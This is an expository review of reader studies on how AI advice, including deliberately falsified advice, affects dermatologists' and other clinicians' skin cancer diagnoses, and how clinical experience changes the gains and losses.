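# Clinician Experience and Misleading AI Advice in Skin Cancer Diagnosis, and What It Suggests About Soldiers and Wrong Target Identifications

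## How reader studies measure the effect of AI advice

Computer programs that classify images now advise people whose mistakes can be fatal. They may show a dermatologist a percentage for each disease a mole could be, or label a distant vehicle as friendly or hostile for a soldier. The advice helps when it corrects a person's mistake and does harm when it misleads someone who would have been right without it. Both effects may depend on the person's training, which matters when deciding who should get such advice. Researchers have measured these effects in skin cancer diagnosis with reader studies, experiments in which clinicians ("readers") diagnose a fixed set of images whose true diagnoses the experimenters already know.

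### Skin lesions and their true diagnoses

Melanoma, which grows from the skin's pigment cells, is the skin cancer most likely to kill. Basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma are far more common and usually less dangerous. An early melanoma can look like an ordinary mole, so a clinician has to balance the risk of missing one against the harm of cutting out many benign moles.

The usual aid is the dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifier that reduces reflection from the skin's surface. It shows colours and structures in the upper layers of skin that the naked eye cannot see (Pham, Chan and colleagues, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, 2026). Clinicians look for features such as pigment networks, dots, streaks and blood vessels, then either recognise the overall pattern or add up a score. The technique, dermoscopy, takes practice. According to *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty,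 and Clinical Experience* (2025), novices without formal training often do no better with the instrument than without it.

Two percentages describe how well a reader does. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader clears. Someone who flags 15 of 20 melanomas and clears 64 of 80 harmless moles has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80%. Neither figure means much alone, because anyone can raise sensitivity by flagging more cases. In 2018, reviewers for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, addressed this by comparing sensitivities at a fixed specificity of 80%. *From the Cochrane Library* reports that, at that specificity, adding dermoscopy raises the predicted sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma from 79% to 93%.

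Sensitivity and specificity differ widely among readers. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3% for melanoma. Inexperienced dermatologists had 78.0% and 69.5%. Primary care physicians caught only 49.5% of melanomas but correctly cleared 91.3% of other lesions, as expected of readers who rarely call a lesion melanoma.

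To score a reader's diagnosis, experimenters need to know the correct one. The best evidence is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the removed tissue under a microscope, but it would be unethical to cut out every harmless-looking mole for an experiment. Studies therefore usually combine biopsies with other evidence. For the image set that Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler and their co-authors used in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), pathology settled 786 of 1,511 cases. Another 458 lesions counted as benign because they had not changed in more than a year and a half of repeated imaging. Experts agreed on 260 straightforward cases, and a laser imaging method settled the remaining seven. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues reviewed twelve studies in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) and found only two that had a biopsy for every image.

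Tschandl and colleagues also left out controversial cases with ambiguous pathology reports. That is sensible for scoring, but it makes the test cases more clear-cut than those in a clinic. The commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) argues that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed the lesions in a reader study, whereas clinicians see unselected lesions under imperfect light.

### First answer, advice, final answer

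In nine of the twelve studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, the same reader judged the same case first without AI and then with it. A test described in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), the paper that introduced an AI model named PanDerm, is a clear example. It ran as follows:

1. The reader opened a batch of ten dermoscopic images on a website: three moles, two melanomas and one example each of five other conditions.
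2. For each image the reader chose one of seven diagnoses.
3. The AI's output then appeared as bars and numbers, with a percentage for every one of the seven diagnoses. The percentages add up to 100, and the usual name for this format is multiclass probabilities.
4. The reader chose again, either keeping the first diagnosis or switching.
5. The experimenters compared both answers with the true diagnosis.

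The net gain is accuracy after the advice minus accuracy before it, in percentage points. Tschandl and colleagues had used the same before-and-after sequence with 302 readers.

This design compares each reader's answers with and without advice, so differences in skill between readers cannot be mistaken for an effect of the AI. However, some readers would change their minds on seeing an image again even without advice, and a simple before-and-after count attributes those changes to the AI. One study in Krakowski and colleagues' review, by Lee and colleagues in South Korea, spread the steps out. Readers saw 100 images, saw them again two weeks later with information about the patient, and saw them a third time two weeks after that with the AI's output added. Other researchers gave each reader one set of images without advice and a different set with it. This avoids showing any image twice,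 but one set may be easier than the other.

It also matters whether readers see the AI's advice before or after they form a view. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that people who see the advice first may comply with it more. People who answer first can still become complacent when the AI agrees with them. Results from the usual design, in which readers answer first, may therefore not carry over to a device that displays its label straight away.

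### The four outcomes of advice

For each image, advice can turn a wrong answer into a right one, turn a right answer into a wrong one, leave a right answer standing or leave a wrong answer standing. (A reader can also swap one wrong diagnosis for another, which for accuracy counts as wrong throughout.)

Suppose two readers, A and B, diagnose the same ten images. At first, both get images 1 to 6 right and images 7 to 10 wrong. The AI is wrong on images 5 and 6 and right on the other eight. Reader A accepts the AI's correction on images 7 and 8, keeps the wrong answer on 9 and 10, and ignores the bad advice on 5 and 6. Reader B adopts the AI's diagnosis every time.

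| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong to right | 2 | 4 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 2 |
| Unchanged right | 6 | 4 |
| Unchanged wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Right at the end | 8 | 8 |
| Net gain | 20 points | 20 points |

The two have the same net gain, but B made two errors that B would not have made alone. If images 5 and 6 are the only melanomas in the batch, B's sensitivity for melanoma fell from 100% to zero while B's overall accuracy rose. Pham and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine the cases where clinician and AI disagree, and to show when clinicians accept the AI's recommendation and when they reject it.

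The measured effect of wrong advice also depends on the denominator. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians dropped a correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. A share of all cases depends heavily on how often the computer is wrong. Reader B dropped a right answer in two of ten cases, or 20%, but did so in both of the cases where B was initially right and the advice was wrong, or 100%. Only the second figure describes how B responds to bad advice. Whether the corrections outweigh the new errors over many cases then depends on how often the advice is wrong, and a short formula can express that balance.

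B showed automation bias on images 5 and 6, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Romeo and Conti call these errors of commission and errors of omission. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) instead distinguish a weak form, in which the user never consults easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. A reader study that records only two answers per image usually cannot tell the weak form from the strong one.

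Reader A's refusals on images 9 and 10 fit the definition of algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. But the counts record only what a reader did, not why. Reader A may have had no distrust of software and simply found the lesion convincing. Automation bias is not necessarily specific to automation either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. When the AI repeats a mistake the reader has already made and the reader keeps the wrong answer, the before-and-after count registers no harm, even if the AI's agreement stopped the reader from reconsidering.

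### Falsified advice and natural errors

Experimenters have few chances to study the harm done by an accurate AI. The network that Tschandl and colleagues built was right on 80.3% of its test images, so it would be wrong on about two images in a typical batch of ten. If a reader alone is right 60% of the time, and the reader's mistakes are independent of the AI's, wrong advice could replace a right answer on only about 1.2 images per batch (0.2 × 0.6 × 10). The true number is probably lower, because the lesions the AI gets wrong may well be harder for readers too.

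Researchers therefore falsify the advice. Where the network's leading diagnosis was correct, Tschandl and colleagues swapped the percentages so that a random incorrect diagnosis had the highest one. In an informal account, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler call this simulating a "rogue" AI. In the formal paper, the researchers are more concerned with an ordinary failure, in which someone applies the software to images unlike those it was trained on. They treat a deliberate attack as a more remote possibility.

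Sánchez describes a similar experiment with mammograms, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Their 27 radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Sánchez accepts this as evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of the harm in routine screening, because systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

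Researchers can instead wait for or collect natural errors, the mistakes an AI makes by itself. Sánchez reports a study of ten British breast-screening readers who looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The additional misses were errors of omission in the sense above. The researchers still had to load the test set with the AI's failures to get enough of them.

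Natural errors can also differ in kind from planted ones. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) follows the first 1,230 lesions that reached a group of specialist clinics after an AI assessment. The AI's diagnosis matched the later biopsy in only 28.6% of cases. This is probably due in part to deliberate caution, since the software may label a lesion a melanoma when it puts the chance at 5%, because a false alarm is safer than a missed cancer. A randomly chosen wrong diagnosis is not biased toward caution and can label a melanoma a harmless mole. It may be cruder than a natural error and so easier to spot, or it may be harder to resist if it is shown with the high percentage that the AI had given to the true diagnosis. Studies with falsified advice can show what people do when the advice is wrong, but only natural errors can show how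 often people will face wrong advice and what kinds of mistakes it will contain.

### What counts as experience

Researchers who say that experienced readers gain less from AI, or resist it better, define experience differently. Tschandl and colleagues asked readers how long and how regularly they had used dermoscopy, sorted them into five grades from under one year to more than ten, and checked their claims against short screening tests of skill. Krakowski and colleagues grouped people by profession into dermatologists, residents (doctors still in specialist training), and everyone else, from general practitioners to medical students. The ten-image PanDerm test used scores on introductory levels of the website. Roughly the bottom quarter of the 41 participants became the "low" group, so the label describes a rank among participants rather than a fixed standard. A second reader study in the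 same paper grouped readers by profession, with dermatology specialists and trainees together.

The same clinician can easily rank differently on these measures. A general practitioner with twelve years of dermoscopy experience would be in the top grade by years and the least specialised group by profession, and could have any test score.

Groups also differ in how accurate they are before seeing advice, which affects the measured effect of advice however one defines the groups. Out of ten cases, a reader who initially gets five right has five answers that advice could correct and five that it could spoil, while a reader who gets nine right has one to correct and nine to spoil. Novices can therefore show a larger net gain than experts without being more willing to follow advice, and wrong advice can spoil more of the experts' answers.

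A senior dermatologist may be a beginner with AI. Romeo and Conti suggest that knowledge of the task and knowledge of AI together affect whether people rely on a system too much or too little. But training in AI doesn't guarantee that physicians will resist its errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model, and those whose suggestions contained planted errors reasoned less accurately than the rest. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

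## The 2020 skin cancer study with correct and falsified AI advice

In June 2020, *Nature Medicine* published two experiments by Tschandl and colleagues that are relevant to how experience affects clinicians' response to AI advice. The researchers first measured how much a normally working AI improved clinicians' diagnoses, then how much deliberately wrong advice worsened them.

### Four kinds of support

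The first experiment ran online from May 2019 to January 2020, on a diagnosis game website that the Medical University of Vienna had built. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The researchers recruited them through the mailing lists and social media of the International Society of Dermoscopy, so they were probably more interested in dermoscopy than the average clinician.

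Each batch held 28 dermoscopic images, four for each of seven diagnoses. Three diagnoses counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a class that combined actinic keratoses (scaly, sun-damaged patches that can turn into cancer) with cancers still confined to the top layer of skin. The others were moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (small, firm, harmless nodules) and vascular lesions. The reader diagnosed each image unaided, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered again. A neural network trained on about 10,000 labelled images produced three of the four kinds. The fourth showed how often earlier human readers had chosen each diagnosis.

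| Support | What the reader saw | Average time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI multiclass probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI malignancy score | One percentage, the chance that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| AI image retrieval | The four most similar images from each diagnosis | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
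| Crowd multiclass probabilities | The share of earlier readers who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

Readers had to choose a specific diagnosis, and the malignancy score did not distinguish among the three malignant ones. A score of 84%, for example, added very little for a reader who already suspected cancer. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that such a score may suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Readers still used the score quite sensibly. Although nobody had told them to use a low threshold, on average they switched between benign and malignant diagnoses at a score below 25% rather than at 50%, as if they thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm.

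Image retrieval did not suggest a diagnosis, so readers had to work one out by comparing the lesion with up to 28 others. This took about three times as long as an unaided diagnosis, and readers enlarged fewer pictures as they went on. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* attributes this to lazy human minds, though someone playing a game on a phone may reasonably not want to study 28 small pictures.

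The problem may be specific to this display. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from moles. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points when the AI's prediction came with similar images, and by 4.8 points when it came with only a confidence figure. The similar images matched the AI's answer, so users did not have to work out an answer from them.

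Accuracy rose by 13.3 points when readers saw the AI's percentages, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 11.5 to 15.2. Most of that gain probably came from the percentages rather than from looking at each image twice, because accuracy did not rise when readers took a second look with the malignancy score or the retrieved images.

### What the 13-point gain consisted of

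Readers who saw the network's percentages were about as accurate as the network would have been alone. Their accuracy was 77.0%, and the network's average success rate across the seven diagnoses was 77.7%. That average is a fairer comparison than the network's overall accuracy of 80.3%, because the readers' batches held equal numbers of each diagnosis, while more than half the images in the network's test set were moles.

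This fits poorly with the paper's abstract, where Tschandl and colleagues write that AI support improved accuracy over both physicians alone and AI alone. Their evidence for the improvement over AI alone is a simulation in which they pooled the votes of three to five readers and averaged them with the network's percentages. On 600 images, the pooled readers were right 73.7% of the time, the network 76.9% and the combination 81.0%. The experiment did not show that one person who reads the percentages and then decides can also beat the network.

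The gain also varied widely by diagnosis and was largest, at 31.5 points, for the class of actinic keratoses and superficial cancers. These lesions made up a seventh of every batch, so they contributed about 4.5 points of the 13.3-point overall gain. They were rare in the pool from which the researchers drew the images, at 43 of 1,412. A clinic that sees mostly moles could therefore get a different benefit from the same software.

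The researchers found a likely reason the network did well on actinic keratoses. Heat maps showed that the skin around the lesion influenced the network's output more for this class than for the others. Actinic keratoses grow on skin with chronic sun damage, and the researchers suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue. They taught the clue to 189 medical students, whose accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The students had answered the same 25 images before the teaching, so repetition may explain some of the improvement, but most of it was on the lesions to which the clue applied. Students who have learned the clue can still use it when the AI is wrong.

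### Experience and switching

More experienced readers tended to have a smaller net gain. The correlation between experience and gain was −0.18 (confidence interval −0.28 to −0.07), so the relationship is probably real but weak. Squaring the correlation shows that experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gain between readers.

The correlation between experience and gain may be stronger than it looks, because the experiment measured each person's gain roughly. If the four kinds of support were equally common, the 13,428 ratings amount to about 11 images per reader with the AI's percentages. A single image then changes a reader's gain by nine percentage points, and random variation of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero. Other results support the direction of the correlation. Non-dermatologists gained most in the pooled results of Krakowski and colleagues, and the lowest-scoring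 readers gained most in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. Still, years of experience would be a poor way to predict which individuals will benefit.

Novices, who had less than a year of dermoscopy experience, changed their answers in 26.0% of cases, and experts in 14.7%. Some of that difference arises because novices are wrong more often, and so disagree more often with a network that is usually right. A better measure of willingness to switch is how often readers adopt the network's leading diagnosis after initially disagreeing with it. Across all readers, this happened in 685 of 1,313 disagreements, or 52%.

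These counts also give a rough estimate of how much harm the AI did when its advice had not been falsified. Readers switched answers 685 times, or in about 20 of every 100 readings with the AI's percentages. To produce the net gain, corrections must have outnumbered new errors by about 13 per 100 readings. Even if every switch was either a correction or a new error, there were about 17 corrections and at most three or four new errors per 100. The network was wrong on more than a fifth of the images, but its mistakes spoiled few right answers, partly because readers were often already wrong on those images or kept their own answer.

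### Answer time as a stand-in for confidence

The researchers wanted to know whether readers used the advice differently when they were confident. They judged confidence by response time rather than asking readers about it. An answer counted as confident if it came faster than the reader's own average, and unconfident if it came slower.

By this measure, experts gained 13.4 points when they were unsure (confidence interval 6.3 to 20.6) and lost 0.7 points when they were confident (−6.8 to 5.4). Tschandl and colleagues call the experts' benefit marginal, which seems odd when that gain is as large as the average for all readers. They probably do so because experts usually answered quickly. In an earlier study on the same website, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, experts averaged 2.3 seconds on fast answers,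 7.0 on slow ones and 3.9 overall, so about two thirds of their answers must have been fast. If the same was true here, the experts' overall gain was only about four points.

The researchers conclude from this result that confident experts should ignore the AI or not consult it at all. This rule is based on 15 readers, the only ones with more than ten years' experience, and the confidence interval includes a gain of five points. Their reason, that confident experts are usually right and need no help, is only partly convincing. Experts in Rinner and colleagues' data were right on 74.1% of their fast answers, against 55.6% of their slow ones. An AI could still have corrected some of the roughly one quarter of fast answers that were wrong.

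Even when experts were confident, they switched diagnoses in 29.8% of the cases where the AI's leading diagnosis contradicted theirs, compared with 53.9% when they were unsure. The confidence intervals of these two figures overlap because there were so few experts. The experts' net gain when confident was close to zero, so the switches they made then seem to have done about as much harm as good.

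Later work supports answer time as a rough sign of confidence, though more for some groups than others. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, recorded answer time and stated confidence for 50 clinical photographs. Overall, slower answers went with lower confidence and lower accuracy. Board-certified dermatologists were right on 80% of their quickest answers and 50% of their slowest. Medical students did poorly whether they were quick or slow. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 15 points, and they were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

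A rule of ignoring the AI when they feel sure would therefore be risky for novices. The least experienced readers in the 2020 experiment did the opposite, tending to accept contradictory advice even when they had answered quickly. This mostly served them well because the AI was more accurate than they were.

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents took less time and felt more confident when they were right, but their confidence matched their accuracy poorly. An exploratory analysis found that errors of the type the experimenters had tried to induce with misleading information took about as long as correct diagnoses. Someone misled by a cue may therefore show no hesitation.

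### How the percentages affected switching

When readers changed their minds, they almost always moved to the diagnosis with the highest percentage. They tended to keep an answer that disagreed with the AI only if their answer was second or third on the AI's list. They were also more likely to switch when the gap between the two percentages was larger. For example, someone who had chosen melanoma would be more likely to switch to mole if the screen showed 90% for mole and 3% for melanoma than if it showed 48% and 41%.

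This is reasonable as long as high percentages go with correct diagnoses, because a reader can then accept the AI's diagnosis when the evidence for it is strong and keep their own when it is weak. But a wrong diagnosis displayed with a high percentage will also be persuasive.

When Tschandl and colleagues tested the network on 1,521 dermoscopic photographs that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of themselves, its share of correct diagnoses fell to 53.9%, from 76.2% on the standard test images. Some of the new photographs were of low quality, and others showed kinds of lesion absent from the network's training images. The network still flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, partly because one suspicious photograph was enough to flag a patient, but the sample contained no melanomas.

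In a small test closer to clinical practice, 11 physicians reconsidered lesions they had earlier examined in person, without being told that the patients were their own. With the AI's percentages, their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. They changed seven of 45 decisions on benign lesions from excision to monitoring, and the number of cancers switched from excision to monitoring did not increase. That result was encouraging, but the researchers had not falsified the AI's advice in this test. The paper's reviewers had pressed them to make the work more clinically relevant, and the researchers' additions included a test of what happens when the AI is faulty.

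### The experiment with falsified advice

The second experiment ran for about a month, from January to February 2020, with 155 readers. The only support was the AI's multiclass probabilities. Each batch contained 17 images:

- seven from the standard test set, one per diagnosis, with the network's own percentages;
- two from the same test set with falsified percentages;
- eight from the patients' own photographs.

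To falsify the advice for an image, the researchers moved the top percentage from the correct diagnosis to a random wrong one. For example, if the network had assigned 85% to melanoma and 1% to vascular lesion for an image of a melanoma, the reader might see 85% for vascular lesion.

Readers had a median net gain of 9.5 points on the unaltered test images and a median net loss of 6.3 points on the falsified ones. Both changes were far too consistent across readers to attribute to chance. The researchers concluded that faulty AI can mislead clinicians of every level, including experts.

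A median loss of 6.3 points is still smaller than it could have been. Suppose readers had started with 63.6% of the falsified images right, as in the first experiment, and had given way to wrong advice in 52% of disagreements, as they did with the network's ordinary advice. They would have lost about 33 points on average. The comparison is loose because it sets a median against an average, and because readers who start out right are probably more confident and harder to sway. But it does suggest that readers rejected most of the falsified advice. Half of them lost 6.3 points or less, and some of those may have lost nothing.

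The loss also refers to accuracy across all seven diagnoses, not to the number of cancers missed. For a melanoma, four of the six possible wrong labels were benign and two were malignant. A reader who switched from melanoma to basal cell carcinoma would count as misled, the same as one who switched from melanoma to mole. The first patient would probably still have the lesion removed, while the second error could be fatal.

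### Whether experts were as vulnerable as novices

Given the number of readers in each group, the experiment provides little evidence about whether experience protects clinicians from falsified advice. The summary that such advice misled everyone could easily be misread as evidence that experience gives no protection.

| Dermoscopy experience | First experiment | Falsified-advice experiment |
|---|---|---|
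| Less than 1 year | 49 | 65 |
| Occasional use for more than 1 year | 45 | 30 |
| Regular use for 1 to 5 years | 110 | 29 |
| Regular use for more than 5 years | 83 | 17 |
| More than 10 years | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 302 | 155 |

Readers in the experiment with falsified advice were much less experienced than those in the first experiment. The two lowest experience grades made up 61% of the group, compared with 31% in the first. The median loss of 6.3 points therefore describes mostly beginners and occasional users. Differences between the readers may also help explain why the median gain from good advice was lower than the average gain in the first experiment, though a median and an average are not directly comparable.

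Only 14 readers had more than ten years' experience, and they saw just two falsified images in each batch. If all 14 completed one batch and abandoned a right answer on one falsified image in ten, chance alone would make an estimate of their loss uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The same experts could easily have appeared immune or twice as vulnerable as they were. Readers could complete more than one batch, but even three batches each would leave an uncertainty of more than six points.

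Tschandl and colleagues plotted the change for each grade of experience and wrote that all groups were susceptible. The statistical tests they report for falsified advice pool all the readers, and none examines whether experts lost less than novices or whether the experts' loss alone differed from zero. The experiment is good evidence that false percentages can mislead clinicians as a group, but it leaves open whether experience protects them substantially, slightly or not at all.

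Even a precise figure for each group's loss of accuracy would need adjusting, because the experts started out more accurate. If experts lost six points from a starting accuracy of 75% and novices six from 50%, the experts would have abandoned 8% of their right answers and the novices 12%. Adjusting requires counts of switches from right to wrong answers. The public description of Tschandl, *The HAM10000 dataset*, lists a file of ratings made with and without AI support in the first experiment, so other researchers can count these switches for the network's natural errors. It lists no corresponding file for the falsified advice.

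### How falsified errors differ from natural ones

The falsified percentages were probably more concentrated on one diagnosis than those of a natural error. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, trained a similar network and tested it on the same 1,511 images. They measured its uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one diagnosis gets 100% and rises as the percentages spread out. The median was 0.30 bits across all images, roughly equivalent to a 95%–5% split between two diagnoses, and 1.13 bits across the 298 images the network got wrong, closer to a 70%–20%–10% split among three.

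The AI's natural errors thus tended to come with visible signs of uncertainty. The falsified advice lacked those signs because it reused the percentages of a correct and usually confident prediction. Readers in the first experiment switched to the AI's diagnosis more often when the gap between percentages was wide, so the false advice was probably harder to resist than an ordinary mistake would have been.

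Choosing the wrong label at random had the opposite effect, because it could make the false advice easier to reject than a network's natural mistakes, which often involve lesions that look alike. The network that Barata and colleagues trained missed 38.6% of melanomas, and when they later retrained it to miss fewer, the improvement came mainly from melanomas it had called moles. With a random wrong label, a melanoma is called a mole only one time in six. It is just as likely to be called a vascular lesion, which many readers could dismiss at a glance.

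Falsified and natural errors also occur on different images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs and selected images that every network misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. Their agreement with the true diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the easier images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Poor image quality explained part of the failure.

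These were extreme cases, and an image that one network misclassifies will often be easier than an image that five misclassify. But the direction matters for the 2020 result, because when an AI makes a mistake by itself, the reader is more likely to be wrong already, and the advice has fewer right answers to overturn. The reader may also know too little to notice the mistake. Falsification puts the error on an image that the network could classify correctly, where readers probably start with more right answers and firmer opinions. The loss of 6.3 points combines all these effects, and nobody can convert it into the harm from a natural error without knowing how large each one is.

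The readers' situation was artificial in other ways. They had no warning that some of the advice was false and no reason to expect sabotage, but they may still have noticed that the AI was unreliable. Between three and four of the nine standard test images in a batch were expected to come with wrong advice, counting the two falsified ones and the network's own mistakes. Rinner and colleagues write that, in the website's usual format, players could compare their answers with the correct diagnoses only after finishing a round. Anyone who played several rounds could have learned to be cautious in a way that a clinician with a normally reliable system could not.

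Participants also had no patient to examine or question, and they lost only points in a game for a wrong answer. A clinician who could be liable for a missed melanoma might look again before accepting an implausible label, but might also defer to the software for fear of having to explain overruling it. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Whether the trust that helps is also the trust that harms

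Tschandl and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that clinicians benefit from AI only if they trust it enough to change their minds, but that this trust makes them vulnerable to performing below their normal level if the AI develops a fault. On this view, the benefit and the vulnerability both depend on trust, so training people to be more sceptical would reduce both.

The researchers did not measure trust, so this is an interpretation of the switching. It fits the results, because readers deferred to a high percentage at the top of the list, and this habit would produce gains when the percentages were correct and losses when they were false. But the argument holds fully only if people cannot tell good advice from bad. Someone who can tell them apart could accept more corrections without accepting more errors.

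*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people distinguish right from wrong AI advice across ten datasets, including two on skin lesions. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 20% of cases, so they were only somewhat more willing to follow good advice than bad. Berger and colleagues concluded that people relied on the AI too little overall and were too poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Increasing people's trust in the AI can, on its own, remedy only the first problem.

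The 2020 paper did not settle whether explaining the AI's reasoning would help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Tschandl later tested this with Xu and colleagues. Among people without medical training, a correct prediction with only a confidence figure raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 14.6. When a language model added a written explanation, the gain grew to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1. The explanations made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right, much as the trust argument implies. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another decision task, where richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

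The 153 primary care physicians whom Xu and colleagues tested seem to be an exception. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with the AI, yet its wrong predictions did them almost no harm. This is partly because the physicians had to name a skin disease without a list of options and got only 11.5% right unaided, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. But medical students followed the AI more on the same task, which suggests that medical knowledge also gave some protection.

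Percentages that better reflect how likely the AI is to be wrong might also weaken the link between benefiting from correct advice and being misled by false advice. Barata and colleagues retrained their network with rewards and penalties that dermatologists had set for different mistakes. The new version missed fewer melanomas and spread its percentages more widely across diagnoses, especially when it was wrong. In a test with 89 dermatologists, accuracy rose from 68.0% without support to 75.3% with the original network and 79.9% with the retrained one. The retraining changed both the diagnoses and the apparent certainty, so the extra gain cannot be credited to the more cautious percentages alone. The dermatologists also saw no falsified advice. Percentages that show doubt can warn a reader about an ordinary mistake, but they give no protection if a fault or deliberate tampering has changed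 the percentages too.

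## Later skin cancer studies in tests and in clinics

Later studies largely confirm that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI advice than specialists do. There is much less evidence on how clinicians with different levels of experience cope with the AI's mistakes, and especially little from real patients.

### Whether novices still gain most

Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten studies from 2020 to 2022, including the first experiment by Tschandl and colleagues. Across all clinicians, sensitivity was 74.8% without AI advice and 81.1% with it, while specificity was 81.5% without advice and 86.1% with it. Every professional group improved, by different amounts:

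| Group | Studies | Sensitivity, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8%, 86.5% | 79.2%, 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 6 | 77.8%, 85.4% | 80.1%, 87.6% |
| Other clinicians, including general practitioners, nurses and medical students | 4 | 66.3%, 79.3% | 70.1%, 80.9% |

The non-dermatologists in the last row gained most on both measures, partly because they had more mistakes to correct. It is fairer to compare the share of its own mistakes that each group avoided with AI. Non-dermatologists avoided about 39% of their missed cancers, and dermatologists avoided 26%. For false alarms, the shares were almost equal, at 36% for non-dermatologists and 38% for dermatologists. The non-dermatologists' lower starting point can therefore explain their larger gain on false alarms, but not all of their larger gain in finding cancers.

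Krakowski and colleagues found that non-dermatologists with AI did about as well as dermatologists without it, with no significant difference between the two groups. But the confidence interval for the assisted non-dermatologists' sensitivity runs from 71.0% to 85.7%, so they could still have been well behind.

Krakowski and colleagues advise caution about the group results because each depends on so few studies. The groups also came from partly different studies, with different AI systems and lesions, so some of the difference between them may not be due to experience. The statistical tests compare each group's results with and without AI, but they don't test whether one group gained more than another. The results also combine interns, who may have almost no dermatology training, with dermatology residents, which could hide a large difference between them.

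The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* avoids some of these problems, because all 41 readers used the same AI, PanDerm, and drew their batches from the same images. Average accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with its help. The gain was 17 percentage points for the 11 least skilled readers, 12 points for the 21 in the middle, and 6 points for the nine most skilled. Accuracy on melanomas rose from 69% to 83%. That improvement is more valuable than the one in 2020, which was largest for actinic keratoses.

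PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, so readers who used it matched its accuracy. The readers in 2020 had also matched their network, at about 77%. If people of every skill level end up close to the AI's accuracy, those who start lowest gain the most. How much experts gain then depends heavily on how good the AI is, and an AI no better than they are will add little.

However, readers with AI help do not always do as well as the AI alone. In another test in the same paper, 37 readers looked at ordinary photographs of 128 skin conditions and named up to three diagnoses for each case. Dermatologists graded the first diagnosis from 1 (badly wrong) to 4 (exactly right). The readers' average grade rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with PanDerm's help, which closed only about a third of the gap between their unaided grade and PanDerm's own 3.6.

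Generalists again gained more than people with dermatology training. They changed their diagnosis in 28.6% of cases, compared with 12.9% in the dermatology group. Averaged over the conditions, their chance of including the right diagnosis among the three they named rose by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 points in the dermatology group.

The PanDerm researchers think that readers did worse than the AI because they used its advice selectively, and they regard this as a healthy sign of independence. That interpretation is generous, because readers who accepted mainly the right suggestions and rejected mainly the wrong ones would have done better than the AI, and these readers did far worse.

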